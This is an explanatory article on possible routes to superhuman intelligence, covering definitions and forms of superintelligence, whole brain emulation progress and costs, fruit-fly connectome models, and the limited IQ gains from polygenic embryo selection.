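# Routes to superhuman intelligence beyond machine learning, and how humans could recognise it

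## What superhuman intelligence means and how it might arrive

Superhuman intelligence is mental ability greater than that of the most capable people. Narrow forms already exist. A pocket calculator, for example, multiplies faster and more reliably than anyone alive. A mind better than people at almost everything is still hypothetical, though companies now pursue it openly and Meta has named a laboratory after it. Most of that effort goes into machine learning, in which people set up a program that improves by working through data. Other routes are possible. Scientists might copy a human brain into software or raise people's intelligence. AI systems might take over the design of their successors, or an ability that nobody planned might appear in some large system of people and machines. Success by any of these routes would be hard to recognise, because people would be judging a mind better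 than their own.

### One task, or nearly all of them

A system is superhuman at a task when it does that task better than the best humans. DeepMind's program AlphaGo is superhuman at the board game Go. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) gives it the top rating for Go but notes that it is not even competent at anything else.

That rating comes from a scheme with two scales, performance and generality, set out in *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). Performance is how well a system does compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so a program's English prose is compared only with that of people fluent in English. A system that matches or beats half of them is competent, one that matches or beats 90% is expert, and one that beats everybody is superhuman. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level. Both scales measure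 only what a system can do, not how it does it or whether it experiences anything while doing it. A copied brain and a trained network could therefore get the same rating even if they worked in entirely different ways.

Superintelligence lies at the far end of both scales. The usual definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) contrasts this with a "savant", a system far ahead of people in only one or a few domains, such as a pocket calculator or software that predicts the shapes of proteins. The paper's hypothetical superintelligence beats people in 17 of 20 domains, so "virtually all" allows a few exceptions.

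Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, did not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences. They can do things that no individual can, but nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community, and in many fields it performs much worse than a single brain. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, instead use human groups as the standard a superintelligence must beat. It must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. The 2010 limit prevents the experts from building an AI to do the work. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to match an ordinary person across the full range of tasks.

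They also point to a formal measure, due to Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which averages an agent's performance over every task that a computer could in principle pose, with more weight on the simpler ones. The measure gives "more intelligent" a precise meaning, but nobody can compute it, so it doesn't settle whether any actual agent is more intelligent than another. All of these definitions assume that intelligence is something a mind can have more or less of, which some critics dispute.

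### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom's book distinguishes three forms a superintelligence could take. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's notes on the relevant chapter, compares them to the ways one baker can outdo another: baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones.

*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes Bostrom as saying that a speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A software copy of a mathematician that ran a thousand times faster than the original would do a year of thinking in about nine hours. A copy of a chemist would gain less, because laboratory reactions would still take just as long.

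A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser intellects that together far outperform any existing mind across many general fields. An example would be a million copies of one capable engineer working on every part of an airliner at once. This form of superintelligence depends on work that can be divided. Ten people searching the internet for the same fact find it only a little sooner than one person would, as *Superintelligence 5* points out, whereas one person working ten times as fast finds it in a tenth of the time.

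The third form, quality superintelligence, is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. It is usually explained by comparing humans with other animals. No number of chimpanzees, given any amount of time, would arrive at the proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, which a bright schoolchild can follow. In roughly the same way, a quality superintelligence could solve some problems that no number of people could solve in any amount of time. This form is the hardest to quantify, because one can count copies and time a computation, but it is far from clear what ten times the quality would mean.

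Bostrom expects that any of the three forms could eventually lead to the other two, since a sufficiently able mind of one kind could work on building the others. Knowing which form comes first therefore helps a judge decide what to look for early on, but is much less useful for predicting the eventual outcome.

### Where the design comes from

The book lists five paths, which *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* summarises: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, improved biological cognition, brain–computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. Specialists have disagreed sharply about them. Bostrom and Müller asked several groups which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, and let them choose more than one. None of the hundred most cited authors in AI chose brain emulation, but 46% of participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence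 did. By 2026, opinion and funding had shifted heavily towards AI. Genewein and colleagues, for example, discuss four paths, all of which start from an AI system.

The industry has taken the path of machine learning under human direction. Researchers choose the structure of a network, which consists of many simple units joined by adjustable numbers. They assemble a large body of text and other data, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers until the network predicts that data well. Further training rewards it for completing tasks. Nobody programs the resulting abilities by hand. Progress comes from better chips (about 1.5 times more computation per dollar each year), larger budgets (2.5 times) and more efficient methods (3 times). Genewein and colleagues multiply these and round down to a tenfold yearly growth in effective computation, with wide uncertainty on each factor. This route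 would probably produce the collective form first. Once a trained system does a job as well as a person, its owner can start as many copies as the hardware allows, and millions of fast copies might amount to a superintelligence even if each stayed at human level.

Whole brain emulation means software that reproduces the internal causal workings of a particular brain at a chosen level of detail, whereas a simulation need only match a system's outputs. Bostrom described the procedure for The Conversation in 2014. Technicians would freeze or vitrify a brain, cut it into thin slices and pass the slices through an array of microscopes. Image-recognition software would then extract the connectome, the map of the brain's neurons and their synapses. Programmers would combine this map with models of how each type of neuron behaves and run the result on a very large computer. He thought this would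 require very sophisticated technology but no deep new theory. A faithful copy of an ordinary person would be no cleverer than that person, so emulations would first surpass humans in speed, and soon afterwards as collectives, once the software can be duplicated.

Biological enhancement would improve existing human brains. The methods discussed in Bostrom's 2009 essay *Superintelligence*, which predates his book of the same name, range from infant nutrition and education to drugs for memory and concentration, genetic selection and genetic engineering. They would improve the quality of thought, since none makes neurons fire a thousand times faster, and the gain would be modest compared with the other routes. According to *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, the book argues that biological enhancement alone may produce a weak form of superintelligence, while brain–computer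 interfaces probably won't produce any. Bostrom nevertheless found biological enhancement attractive because more competent people would then oversee the arrival of machine intelligence. Those people would also develop machine intelligence sooner.

AI systems could also design better AI systems, a feedback process that I. J. Good proposed in 1965. AI R&D automation means delegating AI research and engineering to AI systems, while recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI builds better AI, which then continues the process. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that the loop can run through AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computing facilities together and does not require a single program that rewrites itself, so any description of it must specify how much people still do. Weak versions, with human involvement, already operate in the automated search for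 neural network structures and in chip design. The most likely first result is greater speed, because a more efficient design can run faster, or in more copies, on the same hardware. Improvements in the quality of intelligence would matter more, but they are harder to foresee.

The remaining possibility is emergence, in which a whole system gains an ability that its parts lack and that nobody designed. Evolution is a precedent, since it produced human intelligence without a plan. Bostrom's rough calculation suggested that deliberately rerunning evolution on computers would require too much computing power to be practical for a century, though shortcuts might reduce the amount needed. Genewein and colleagues describe a nearer possibility, in which large numbers of AI agents might trade services, divide up work and respond to prices until together they solved problems that no single agent could,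 much as a research institute tackles questions beyond any one polymath. The first superintelligence to emerge this way would be collective almost by definition. If somebody organised the agents for that purpose, the result would be a designed collective rather than an emergent one, even if the two performed alike.

These routes overlap. The AI that helps design AI today is a trained model working under human direction. Brain mapping relies on trained models to trace neurons through microscope images. A partly successful emulation project might produce a new kind of AI that borrows a few of the brain's principles, and people with enhanced intelligence would presumably work on all the other routes. The routes differ in where the design comes from. Emulation takes it from an existing brain, and enhancement alters the design that human genes and development supply. In machine learning, researchers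 design the training, and the training shapes the rest. In the fourth route, earlier AI systems make more and more of the design choices, and in the fifth, no one makes them.

Where an AI's design comes from affects how well its makers understand it. For this reason, Bostrom preferred AI derived from mathematical first principles. He compared imitating the brain to copying a classmate's exam answers, because both can succeed without understanding. The same objection applied to brute-force search. Machine learning in 2026 is closer to brute-force search than to mathematical derivation, because developers know in detail how they trained a system but much less about what it learned.

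### Producing, checking and understanding

Checking an answer is a different ability from producing one, and it can take far less effort. Suppose someone spends an hour on a difficult sudoku and hands the finished grid to a friend. Even if the friend is no good at sudoku, they can check in a couple of minutes that every row, column and block contains the digits 1 to 9 once, and that the digits printed at the start are still in place.

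*When Natural Variables Are Not Enough* (2026), a paper on teaching with sudoku, explains that solving the puzzle on grids of any size is an NP-complete problem. A computer can check a proposed solution to such a problem in a time that grows only moderately with the problem's size, but nobody knows a method that finds solutions to every large case in comparably moderate time.

Less tidy tasks are also often easier to check than to solve. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) examined questions that require long web searches, such as identifying a video game from several obscure clues. Once somebody proposes a game, a few searches show whether its release year and other details fit. In the study, AI models took fewer steps to check an answer than to find one on most of these tasks, and the gap widened as the tasks grew harder.

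The evidence is thinner in hard mathematics. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models write solutions and grade their own steps, then checked those grades against human annotators' judgments. The models judged steps correctly more often than they wrote correct ones, but this shows only that their grading caught some errors. A model that approved every step it wrote would judge steps correctly exactly as often as it wrote correct ones.

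The third ability is understanding, which means grasping why an answer is right well enough to explain it and to say what would change if the question changed. The friend with the sudoku knows that the grid is correct but lacks this understanding, and cannot tell what reasoning the solver used or whether the solver looked at the answers page. The same thing now happens in research. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI generated with AI in a single batch, many of them with formal proofs, which are written so that a small computer program can check every step. A mathematician can be sure that a theorem proved this way holds and still have no idea why. Conversely, a student may thoroughly understand an argument that they could never have found.

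Many important questions have answers that cannot be checked quickly. Suppose a government asks an AI system for a thirty-year energy plan and receives one in minutes. The government could wait thirty years to see how the plan turns out, but even then it would not know how the alternatives would have gone. To decide sooner, it has to judge the reasoning, so its advisers must understand the plan or find someone who does.

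## Copying a human brain into software

Whole brain emulation would copy an existing brain into software, so people could compare the copy with the original. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a detailed roadmap for it in 2008. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the progress since then and estimated that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. Nobody has yet produced a faithful emulation of any animal, not even the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons.

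An emulation, unlike a simulation, must reproduce the brain's internal chain of causes down to a chosen level of detail, such as whole neurons, segments of neurons or individual molecules. Nobody knows how much detail a faithful copy needs, and most estimates of the resources required depend on the answer.

### From living brain to running model

The procedure begins while the brain is alive, because a wiring diagram doesn't show how each neuron responds to its inputs. Electrodes pushed into the tissue detect every spike, the brief electrical pulse with which a neuron signals, but they reach only hundreds to a few thousand neurons. Researchers can also alter an animal's genes so that active neurons glow under a microscope. This method has recorded about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex at once, but at a few frames per second it misses individual spikes. Nobody has recorded more than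 90% of the neurons in any species' brain at the same time. In people, probes inserted during brain surgery have recorded about 100 of the brain's 86 billion neurons at once, for ten to twenty minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that nobody will ever record a complete human brain at this resolution.

Researchers therefore propose to infer the behaviour of human neurons from their structure alone. They would first learn how structure predicts behaviour in small animals, where they can both record a neuron and examine its structure. Experiments on mouse cortex provide some evidence that this could work, since they found that the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength, but a model also needs data on many other properties.

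The next steps require a dead brain. Technicians pump chemicals through it to hold the tissue in place, then remove it and cut it into sections. For electron microscopy, the final sections are usually 30 to 100 nanometres thick, roughly a thousandth of the width of a hair. The main danger is damage, because a nerve fibre one millimetre long runs through 50,000 images at a spacing of 20 nanometres, and lost or torn sections make it harder to follow. Clean cutting also gets more difficult as brains get bigger. If the preparation destroys something important, nobody can recover it.

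The two main imaging methods are electron microscopy and expansion microscopy. Electron microscopes produced nearly all existing connectomes. The fastest use 91 beams and sustain 100 to 200 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) per second, and an advanced instrument costs between $0.5 million and $10 million. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that about twenty of them could scan a mouse brain in four years. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so scanning one would take nearly 200,000 microscope-years. In expansion microscopy, technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells in water, enlarging the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can show the synapses. They can also label particular proteins, which helps to identify different kinds of synapse, whereas electron microscopy shows shapes but very little chemistry. Expansion microscopy has so far been slower. One leading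 version took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre, and at that rate a human brain would take nearly 900,000 microscope-years. That version used a standard microscope, and faster optics could shorten the time a great deal.

Either way, images of a whole human brain at 10-nanometre resolution would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, while all the world's digital storage in 2025 came to about 16 zettabytes. Compression can already shrink such images 128-fold, which would bring the total down to around 20 exabytes, enough to fill several large data centres.

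Software then traces each neuron from image to image, and people correct the places where it has split one neuron in two or joined two together. The cost of a finished neuron, including imaging, has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome, published in 1986, to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, mapping the neurons of a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. To map them all for $10 billion, researchers would have to cut the cost to about 12 cents per neuron, a further drop of more than 800-fold, compared with the 165-fold drop over the past four decades.

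Mammalian neurons are also harder to trace than those of fish or flies. The largest human sample imaged in enough detail is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. It contains around 16,000 cells. When the data came out, people had fully checked 104 of them, and each had taken more than three and a half hours. At that rate a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours. PATHFINDER, an AI system from Google, has reportedly sped up this checking 84-fold on high-quality images. Protein barcodes, which give each neuron its own combination of marker proteins, could also help by letting software match up a neuron's fragments even across a gap. The barcodes have to reach the neurons before death, usually inside a virus, and one of the better viruses for injection into the blood reaches only 5–20% of the brain's cells.

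Once researchers have the map, they must decide how its neurons and synapses behave. The simplest common choice is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which treats a cell as a leaky container of electric charge:

τ du/dt = −(u − u₀) + RI

Here u is the cell's voltage, u₀ its resting voltage, I the incoming current, R the resistance and τ a measure of how slowly the charge leaks away. When u reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and u drops back. A computer needs only 4 to 40 operations to simulate a millisecond of this. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the channels that let sodium and potassium through the cell's membrane, needs a few hundred to well over a thousand, and more if it divides the cell into several compartments. Synapses can have a fixed strength, weaken with use and then recover, or change in lasting ways as the brain learns. The difficulty is lack of data. Many different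 settings reproduce the same recordings, but only some of them are biologically right.

Estimates of the computing power needed to run a human brain vary with these choices. The 2008 roadmap gave a range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second. Zanichelli and colleagues narrowed this range by assuming neurons with five compartments and synapses that change only briefly. Their web summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, puts the requirement at about 10¹⁹ operations per second and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. El Capitan, a leading American supercomputer, has enough memory for this but less than a fifth of the required speed. The biggest bottlenecks are now memory capacity and moving data between chips.

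Researchers at Fudan University in China have run a model with 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. This was a test of hardware, not a copy of anybody's brain. They estimated the wiring from medical scans with voxels three millimetres wide, and a voxel of that size would contain nearly two million neurons.

Finally, the model needs a body, real or virtual, because what an animal does changes what it senses next. This body could be generic or a replica of the original. One reason to use a replica is that people's motor skills fit their own limbs, and their hormones affect their mood and drives. But people who lose a limb or hear through an implant keep their memories and personality, so an emulation might adapt to a body that was merely adequate. In practice, the hard part is connecting the model to the body, because somebody has to decide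 how much muscle force a given rate of neural firing should produce.

### What the virtual flies show

The best test of the whole procedure so far is a simulation of the fruit fly's brain. Philip Shiu and colleagues built it in 2024 from the connectome of an adult fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. They gave every neuron the same properties and set the strength of each connection by counting its synapses. The model predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments confirmed most of those predictions.

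In March 2026 Eon Systems, a start-up in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly next to a flickering display of its brain. The fly walked towards slices of banana, stopped to groom itself and then ate. Eon's chief executive announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Eon planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

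The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), makes more modest claims. Eon connected Shiu's brain model to an existing virtual body. Software read the activity of a few hand-picked neurons every 15 milliseconds and turned it into commands such as "walk forward" or "groom". Separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, then moved the legs. Eon described the activity in the visual system as somewhat "decorative", because it had little effect on what the fly did.

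With controllers this capable, the video reveals little about the brain model. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay written soon after the release, argues that viewers would have seen much the same thing if the connectome had been replaced by a three-line script (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk). Bing Wen Brunton and her team at the University of Washington made a similar point by experiment, according to The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*. They attached a worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The fly walked realistically, although worms have no legs. Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded to The Transmitter that the company's fly was "not a full blown copy". He also co-wrote the 2025 report and owns shares in Eon.

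Eon's model had no nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so it could not have controlled the legs in detail. Newer maps include the nerve cord. Google, the research campus HHMI Janelia and partners made a connectome of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, presented in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 3 September 2026). The connectome has about 166,700 neurons, and *FPGAFly* (2026) describes how to run all of them on a single reprogrammable chip.

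Within days of the male connectome's release, people were posting videos of fly brains that appeared to play the video games Doom and Beat Saber or to steer a robot. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code was public. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains that in most of them the connectome did not carry signals all the way from the senses to movement. The Beat Saber fly had learned a single track, failed on others, and made little use of what it saw. Other hobbyists had trained a flexible program on top of the connectome or adjusted its connections, so the skill could have come from the training rather than from the connectome. The same doubt applies to some academic work, such as *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), which uses the fly's connectome as the layout of a controller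 that then learns to move the body.

To find out what the wiring itself contributes, researchers have to leave out the training and compare the real connectome with a scrambled one. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues did both in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (October 2026). They built a model of 172,433 neurons from a female fly's brain and nerve cord, kept the settings of Shiu's model and placed it in a virtual body. One fixed rule turned smells and approaching objects into activity in the sensory neurons, and another turned the activity of the leg neurons into steps. Across nine arenas with obstacles, the simulated fly reached 95% of the 32 sources of odour. It reached 18% when the researchers shuffled the connections but kept the number and type that each neuron had, and 2% when they replayed the original leg commands with the senses switched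 off. The fly's success therefore depended on both the wiring and the feedback from its senses.

Before putting the model in a body, Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways whose function biologists already know, and only seven passed in full. For example, the escape signal didn't reach the jumping muscle, because in a real fly it travels partly through direct electrical links that the map doesn't record. Smells activated 68% of the cells that encode them, compared with 5–10% in a living fly, until the researchers cut the strength of one class of connection to 15% of its original value. A steering signal turned the virtual fly in the opposite direction from a real one.

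Success with flies may also be weaker evidence about people than it seems. Mineault points out that fly brains are very similar from one animal to the next, and that their wiring largely determines what they do. In the mammalian cortex, learning plays a much greater part.

### The missing chemistry and learning

Current models mostly leave out learning and neuromodulation, in which chemicals such as dopamine change how whole groups of neurons respond. A real fly reacts to sugar differently when it is hungry, but Eon's fly has no hunger. Minnick and colleagues included one form of learning, in which dopamine weakened certain connections until the fly avoided a smell it had once approached. They wrote that rule by hand and applied it in one part of the brain. A full model would need rules for hundreds of signalling chemicals and for changes that take from milliseconds to weeks. These rules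 are hard to measure because the microscopes that show synapses in enough detail require dead tissue, so researchers can't image the same synapse again a week later.

Zanichelli and colleagues also leave long-term learning out of their hardware estimates. The copy they describe could react and perhaps finish a train of thought, but it couldn't form new memories, like a patient with severe amnesia. This matters for any claim that emulations will outperform people at research, because a scientist who can't remember yesterday's results won't get far, no matter how many copies there are or how fast they run.

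### Judging whether a copy is faithful

Zanichelli and colleagues propose minimum criteria for calling a model an "emulation". The model must include almost all of the brain's neurons, follow an accurate map of the synapses and distinguish between types of cell. It must represent each neuron in at least as much detail as an integrate-and-fire model does, and work on the timescale of individual spikes. The full report defines "almost all" as 90% of neurons, whereas the web summary requires 95% of neurons and of brain volume. The summary's criteria don't include learning. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons, one of the report's main authors, sets a higher standard that includes learning, hormones and some cells other than neurons. No existing model meets this higher standard. Meeting the minimum criteria shows only that a model is a candidate, not how accurate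 it is.

Researchers can measure a model's accuracy by testing whether it predicts brain activity that they didn't use to build it. In the ZAPBench benchmark, models receive ten seconds of recorded activity from more than 70,000 neurons in a zebrafish larva and must predict the next thirty. Perfect agreement is unrealistic because small errors grow over time and a living brain doesn't respond identically twice. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested accepting any error smaller than the brain's own variation between trials. But prediction alone can mislead, because a purely statistical model might forecast the activity well without containing anything like the brain's wiring.

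Behaviour is easier to observe. Some neuroscientists have proposed an "embodied Turing test", which a virtual animal passes if it explores, learns and responds to threats just as a real one would. Brunton's worm-brained fly shows that a single behaviour proves little. Realistic behaviour across many unfamiliar situations would be much harder to fake, though no one has yet turned the proposal into a full benchmark.

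A perturbation test is even harder to pass by accident. Researchers silence or stimulate particular neurons in a living animal, do the same in the model and compare the results. A model that gives the right outputs for the wrong reasons will probably fail once its neurons are manipulated. Such tests are already possible in worms, fish and flies.

Researchers can't record enough individual neurons in humans to check a model's predictions in detail, and the methods for switching single neurons on and off aren't available for living people. Anyone judging a human emulation would therefore have to rely on evidence that the same procedure worked in other mammals, and on how the copy behaves.

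An ordinary chatbot can also imitate a person's behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary, which could reproduce the writer's style and opinions well enough to convince friends. If asked about a childhood holiday that the diary never mentions, the model would probably invent one, because a diary contains far less information than its writer's brain. A true emulation would either remember the holiday or report that it couldn't. Donors could therefore seal a list of private memories before the scan, to be used later to test the copy. If the copy recalled most of them, that would be strong evidence that the donor's memories had survived, though not that the copy would reason or learn as the donor did.

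A judge should therefore assess separately whether a program is superhuman and whether it is a faithful copy of a person. A program that beats the best human chess players is superhuman at chess, whether or not it is a copy of anyone. Whether it is a faithful copy matters in situations where nobody has tested it. An employer who pays for a copy of a brilliant physicist wants that physicist's response to a new problem, and an imitation trained on old papers might offer only a plausible guess at it.

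### From faithful to superhuman

A faithful copy of a human brain would be only as able as the original. The obvious ways to try to make it superhuman are to run it faster, run many copies or edit it.

Speed is the least certain of these on present hardware. Models of this kind usually update every tenth of a millisecond of brain time. At a thousand times normal speed, the chips would have a ten-millionth of a second for each update. Light travels 30 metres in that time, and tens of thousands of chips take up more space than that. The chips wouldn't have to exchange signals at every step, because messages between distant parts of a real brain take several milliseconds to arrive, but they would still have very little time to do so. Running the mathematician who does a year's thinking in nine hours would probably require purpose-built machines.

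The number of copies depends on how many chips each one needs. Suppose a copy requires 10¹⁹ operations per second and 2 petabytes of memory, in line with the estimates of Zanichelli and colleagues, and runs on Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip of the early 2020s with 80 gigabytes of memory. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on the large, regular calculations typical of AI, but only about 6.7 × 10¹³ on general arithmetic, which is closer to what a brain model needs. At the lower rate, each copy would take about 150,000 chips to run at normal speed, and 10 million chips could support 67 copies.

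Better software would change this, because most synapses are idle at any given moment and a program could update them only when a spike arrives. The neurons would still need about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, which 5,000 chips could supply, so memory would become the limit. Each copy would need two petabytes, which fill 25,000 chips, so the same stock could run 400 copies. If learning doubled the memory needed for each synapse, the number would fall to roughly 200. Even at the lowest storage estimate in the 2008 roadmap, about 0.6 petabytes, each copy would occupy nearly 8,000 chips.

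At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, one of the 400 copies would cost $50,000 an hour, while the original person might charge $200. If computing continued to get 1.5 times cheaper each year, the copy would take about fourteen years to match that price. It would probably take longer, because memory has improved more slowly than processing. Early emulations would therefore make sense only for work that has to be done by a particular person and can't be bought any other way. Copies of one person would also share the same knowledge and blind spots, at least until they had learned different things.

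Editing could improve the quality of thought as well as the quantity. Engineers might add neurons to a region, strengthen some of its connections, test the result and restore the earlier version if it got worse, which nobody could do with a living person. But many edits would probably do harm, since even drugs that slightly alter the brain's chemistry can impair memory or change someone's mood. Experiments on a copy that may be conscious also raise ethical problems. Judges would also lose their main advantage, which is being able to compare the copy with the original, and would have to assess an edited mind like any other unfamiliar intelligence.

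### Whether emulation will come in time

Estimates of when this might happen have become more optimistic. In 2023 a report for the Wellcome Trust concluded that a complete map of the mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost $7–21 billion for proofreading alone. Schons's essay for Asimov Press estimates that it would now take about five years and $100 million, thanks to expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER. Nobody has yet demonstrated that price, which is less than $1.50 per neuron, at scale. Schons expects the first emulations of flies or fish larvae within years, and of a human brain probably within the next few decades. Eon's plan to emulate a mouse by 2028 looks very unlikely to succeed, since the largest detailed map of a mouse brain covers about 0.2% of it.

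If these estimates are roughly right, emulation will probably come too late to affect the arrival of advanced AI. Emulation is a small field with several unsolved problems, while AI is a vast industry whose systems are already improving quickly. Very capable AI could speed up the analysis, but some of the work would remain slow. Tissue takes days to prepare, experiments on learning take weeks or months, and researchers would want to succeed with mice before they scanned a person. Even with superhuman help, the work could easily take more than a year. Emulations would then have to compete with AI systems for hardware. The 25,000 chips needed for one emulation could run about 1,500 copies of an AI system that needed 16 chips. Schons took up the subject partly in the hope that emulation would make AI safer, but is now less sure that it will because AI is moving so fast.

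There are reasons to doubt this conclusion. The field is so small that a few billion dollars could change its prospects, while the same sum could not do that for AI. Proofreading was its largest expense, and AI is making that kind of work cheaper. Governments might also agree to halt the development of more powerful AI, which would give emulation time to catch up. Even if emulation arrived after more powerful AI, it would still have some uses. People who distrust artificial minds might want a human one that thinks faster or exists in several places at once.

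The first two arguments make an earlier date more plausible, but neither solves the problem of learning. Money and better software can produce a map of a human brain much sooner than they can show how its synapses change over a month. The argument from a halt in AI development is stronger, but it depends on a political agreement that would have to last for years. Without such an agreement, the first superhuman minds are unlikely to be copies of human brains.

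## Raising human intelligence by biological means

Biological enhancement would improve living brains instead of copying them. Parents could choose the embryo with the most promising genes, doctors could edit an embryo's genes, and surgeons could connect an adult's brain to a computer. American companies already sell embryo selection, but it probably adds only a few IQ points on average, far too few to make anyone superhuman.

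### Choosing among embryos

In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory and usually transfer one embryo to the womb. Before they choose, a laboratory can read each embryo's DNA from a few cells. Software then adds up thousands of genetic variants, weighting each by how closely it goes with intelligence in large studies of adults. Geneticists call the total a polygenic score. On average, the embryo with the highest score should grow into a more intelligent person than an embryo picked at random, by this amount:

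expected gain = expected maximum of n standard normal draws × spread of the predicted score among siblings

The first factor is how far the best of n embryos stands above the average one, in standard deviations (the usual measure of spread). It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 3.24 for a thousand, so going from ten embryos to a thousand would only about double the gain. The second factor depends on how well the score predicts intelligence. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points in the population. If a score explains a share R² of the variation, its predictions have a standard deviation of 15 × √R² among unrelated people. Siblings have only half as much genetic variance, so among them it is 15 × √(R²/2).

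Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, used a spread of 7.5 points, which assumes a score that explains half the variation. Selecting the best of ten embryos would then give a gain of about 11.5 points (1.54 × 7.5). Nobody has shown that a score can predict that well. A score that explained a tenth of the variation would reduce the spread to about 3.4 points and the gain to about 5.

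The first careful estimate from real genetic data was lower still. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) simulated embryos from the genomes of real adults and ranked them with a genetic score that explained about 4% of the variation in IQ. Choosing the top-ranked of ten embryos gave an average gain of about 3 IQ points. Choosing from five, a typical number from one round of IVF, gave about 2.5.

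Scores have improved since then. Academic researchers have explained up to 11% of the variation in cognitive ability among unrelated people, and the developers of one commercial score report about 16% on a short reasoning test. But parents are choosing between siblings, and the scores are worse at predicting differences between siblings. Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025), in *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs*, drew on 3,306 pairs of non-identical twins in England and Wales. On a scale where 1 would be perfect prediction, their score reached 0.30 among unrelated adults but only 0.15 between twins. Much of the difference comes from family circumstances, such as the parents' education and income, which correlate with the score but are shared by siblings. In the formula, 0.30 would give a gain of 4.9 points from ten embryos, whereas 0.15 gives about 2.5. The twin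 estimate is uncertain and is consistent with a gain of anywhere from 1 to 4 points.

Companies claim more. In September 2026 the start-up Nucleus Genomics announced a model that it said could "optimize" embryos for 14 IQ points. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026) explains that this is the projected gap between the highest and lowest of ten embryos. Parents who chose at random would get an average embryo, not the worst one, so the gain over random choice is half as large. The company's white paper gives the gain as about 7 points for ten embryos and 5 for five, according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026).

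Those figures follow from Nucleus's claim that its score explains about 19% of the variation between siblings. The formula correctly converts 19% into 7.1 points, but it is uncertain whether the 19% is right. Nucleus tested the score on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry who had taken a short reasoning test, then adjusted the result upwards to allow for the test's unreliability. That adjustment is reasonable for estimating how well the score predicts underlying ability, but the result depends on how unreliable the test is assumed to be.

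Estimates of the largest possible gain from such scores also differ. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis, puts the limit for common genetic variants at about 9 points for the best of ten, based on studies of unrelated people. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, an essay by the geneticist Sasha Gusev, puts it at 6, based on data from siblings. Nucleus's 7 points would exceed Gusev's limit, though part of the excess may come from the adjustment for unreliability. Until independent researchers test the company's score on other siblings, 2.5 to 5 points is a safer estimate. For comparison, Gusev notes that one person's results on two tests a month apart differ by 8 points on average.

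A particular family also can't count on the average gain. Karavani and colleagues considered a case where the score explained 15% of the variation in IQ and average parents chose from ten embryos. The child's expected IQ was 106, but the 95% range ran from 88 to 125, and there was about a one in four chance of an IQ below 100. The embryo with the highest score often isn't the one that would have the highest IQ, either. According to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, in large families with grown-up children, the child with the highest score for height was the tallest only a quarter of the time, although scores predict height much better than intelligence. The American advertising industry's watchdog found that Nucleus hadn't shown it could accurately identify the embryo with the highest IQ, and recommended that the company stop implying that it could. Nucleus said it would appeal.

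In practice several things reduce the gain further. Older women produce fewer embryos, some embryos never lead to a birth, and the scores predict less well for people without European ancestry. Parents who also select for health or height give up some of the gain in intelligence.

Small gains would matter more if many people had them. If everyone gained 5 IQ points, nearly three times as many people would score above 145. That could mean many more excellent scientists, but they would be about as able as today's.

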